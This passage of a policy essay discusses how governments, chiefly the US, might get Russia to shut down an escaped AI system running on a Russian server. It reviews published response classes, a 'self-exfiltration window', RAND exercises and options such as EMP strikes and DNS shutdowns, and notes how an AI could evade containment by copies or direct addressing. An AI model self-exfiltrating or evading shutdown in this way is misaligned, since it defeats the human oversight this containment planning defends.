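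Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a hostile AI system into three classes. Class 0 includes anything up to isolating a single facility. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres and splitting networks, and Class 2 means cutting off power and other critical infrastructure even though many people would suffer. A system on one server in St Petersburg would need only a Class 0 response if Russia cooperated, but if Russia refused, other governments might have to break network links used by millions of people. Each measure is supposed to stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, which only the Russian authorities could easily do for a server in Russia.

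The paper also describes a brief "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but has not yet spread or set up backups, and still depends on machines that people can identify. A request to a single country would help most during this window, but the window would close if that country stalled for a week.

In a study published by the research organisation RAND, Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes coordinate better across borders. They also want governments to track computing resources. In their summary, they do not mention Russia or what to do when a government will not coordinate.

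A RAND exercise gives a better idea of how Washington might behave. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the same two-hour scenario, with 50 participants in all. The participants, about a third of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

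The participants' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid cooperation in locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

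This dilemma would also apply to Russia, though Smith and colleagues do not mention Russia when they describe it. Until American officials knew who controlled a server in Russia, they would not know whether to threaten Moscow or ask for its help. If they did both, Russia would receive a request for help from a government that seemed to be preparing an attack. The exercise cannot show how Russia would respond, because every participant played an American.

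*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also for RAND, examines three measures that the United States might in theory use without anyone's permission against a system that had already spread worldwide. The first is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, an area slightly smaller than Russia, would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the machines, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

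The second is to shut down the internet. The most practical target would be the root servers at the top of the domain name system, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But other machines keep copies of their records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI system could connect by numerical address without a lookup. The other methods would require control of networks outside the United States or action at hundreds of sites around the world. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI system but not remove it.

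The third option is to release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Such programs do not exist yet and could themselves get out of control. Sending one into Russian networks would also look like a cyberattack.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that governments should coordinate before a crisis. The analysis of the nuclear option refers to "adversaries" with nuclear weapons but does not name Russia. It also does not examine the case that matters most here, a known server in one uncooperative country, except to note that a narrower measure, such as cutting a data centre's power, would probably be better when specific targets can be identified. In Russia, that would still require Russian help or sabotage.

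Hendrycks and colleagues are the most willing to consider sabotage. They expect states to disable any rival AI project that threatens their survival, and they call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The measures they describe escalate from spying and covert interference with a project's training to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. They want states to spell out these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

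Their main example is a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. Such a project needs an enormous data centre, which is easy to find and hard to defend. A finished model on one server in Russia would be much harder to attack. It may be impossible to locate, and its owner could restart it from a copy. Attacking it would also mean attacking a nuclear power that is already at war. Ukrainian drones have targeted Russian data centres, so Moscow might well see an American strike on one as part of the same campaign, even if Washington said the strike was about AI.

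The threat of sabotage could still affect a state's decision to shelter a system by raising the foreign penalty for doing so. The threat is most believable against a large, visible, state-run project. It is less believable against a small criminal or uncontrolled system, and more likely to make the host state suspicious, even though this is the case where another government most needs the host state's help.

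### What a request would need

A good request would let Russia check the warning easily and agree without giving up much. It would help if both governments had settled the form of the request in advance, because Russia's past actions against cybercriminals took at least a week.

The evidence should let Russian engineers check the warning against the hosting company's records, without having to trust American intelligence. It should include the server's network address, the times of the attacks, samples of the traffic and a description of what the engineers should find if the warning is true, such as heavy use of the accelerators at those times. These details would show Russia how the sender had traced the server. A corrupt official might also warn the operator, as someone apparently warned the card thief Roman Seleznev. The first message should therefore ask Russia to cut the server's connection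 before anyone contacts the customer, because a large model can be transferred out of the country in a couple of hours.

Russia would need a contact who can receive the warning at any hour and has the power to act on it. A Russian officer who remembers the treason sentences of the FSB officers Dokuchaev and Mikhailov will not want to help an American agency, so the contact would need written authority from the country's leadership to accept such warnings and order a disconnection. Russia's Security Council, which ran the Russian side of the closed working group, would be a natural place for the post.

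The demand should be to disconnect and switch off a list of specific machines. Russian staff could do the work and keep the disks, so no foreigner would need to enter the building. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a still speculative method that could be added, in which an AI program checks a facility on site and reports only whether it complies with agreed limits. That might let Russia prove the system was off without revealing anything else on the server.

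It would help to ask first for a pause, perhaps of 24 hours, while Russian engineers examined the evidence. In the illustrative example, the distrustful state sheltered the uncontrolled system because the total for sheltering was 30 and the total against was 28. If the state would lose only 1 unit of the system's value from a short pause, instead of 10, the total for sheltering falls to 21, and the state agrees to the pause even though it still thinks the warning is probably false. This calculation slightly overstates the case for a pause, since a system that restarts the next day can still cause harm, but by then the engineers would have seen for themselves what was running.

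The request should not ask Russia to hand anyone over. If the operator were a Russian citizen, Article 61 would bar the handover and give officials a lawful reason to reject the whole request. The demand would also give anyone with protectors in the security services a reason to obstruct the shutdown. Prosecutors could send a separate extradition request later, or wait for the suspect to travel. Because the operator would stay free and might start another copy, the first request should also ask whether the server had recently sent out any very large files, and to which addresses.

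The United States could offer to treat Russian warnings in the same way, by promising to disconnect American servers on the same evidence. That would address Putin's complaint about unanswered Russian requests. The United States would give up little if the standard of proof were high enough to stop either side from using the arrangement to shut down machines simply because it disliked them.
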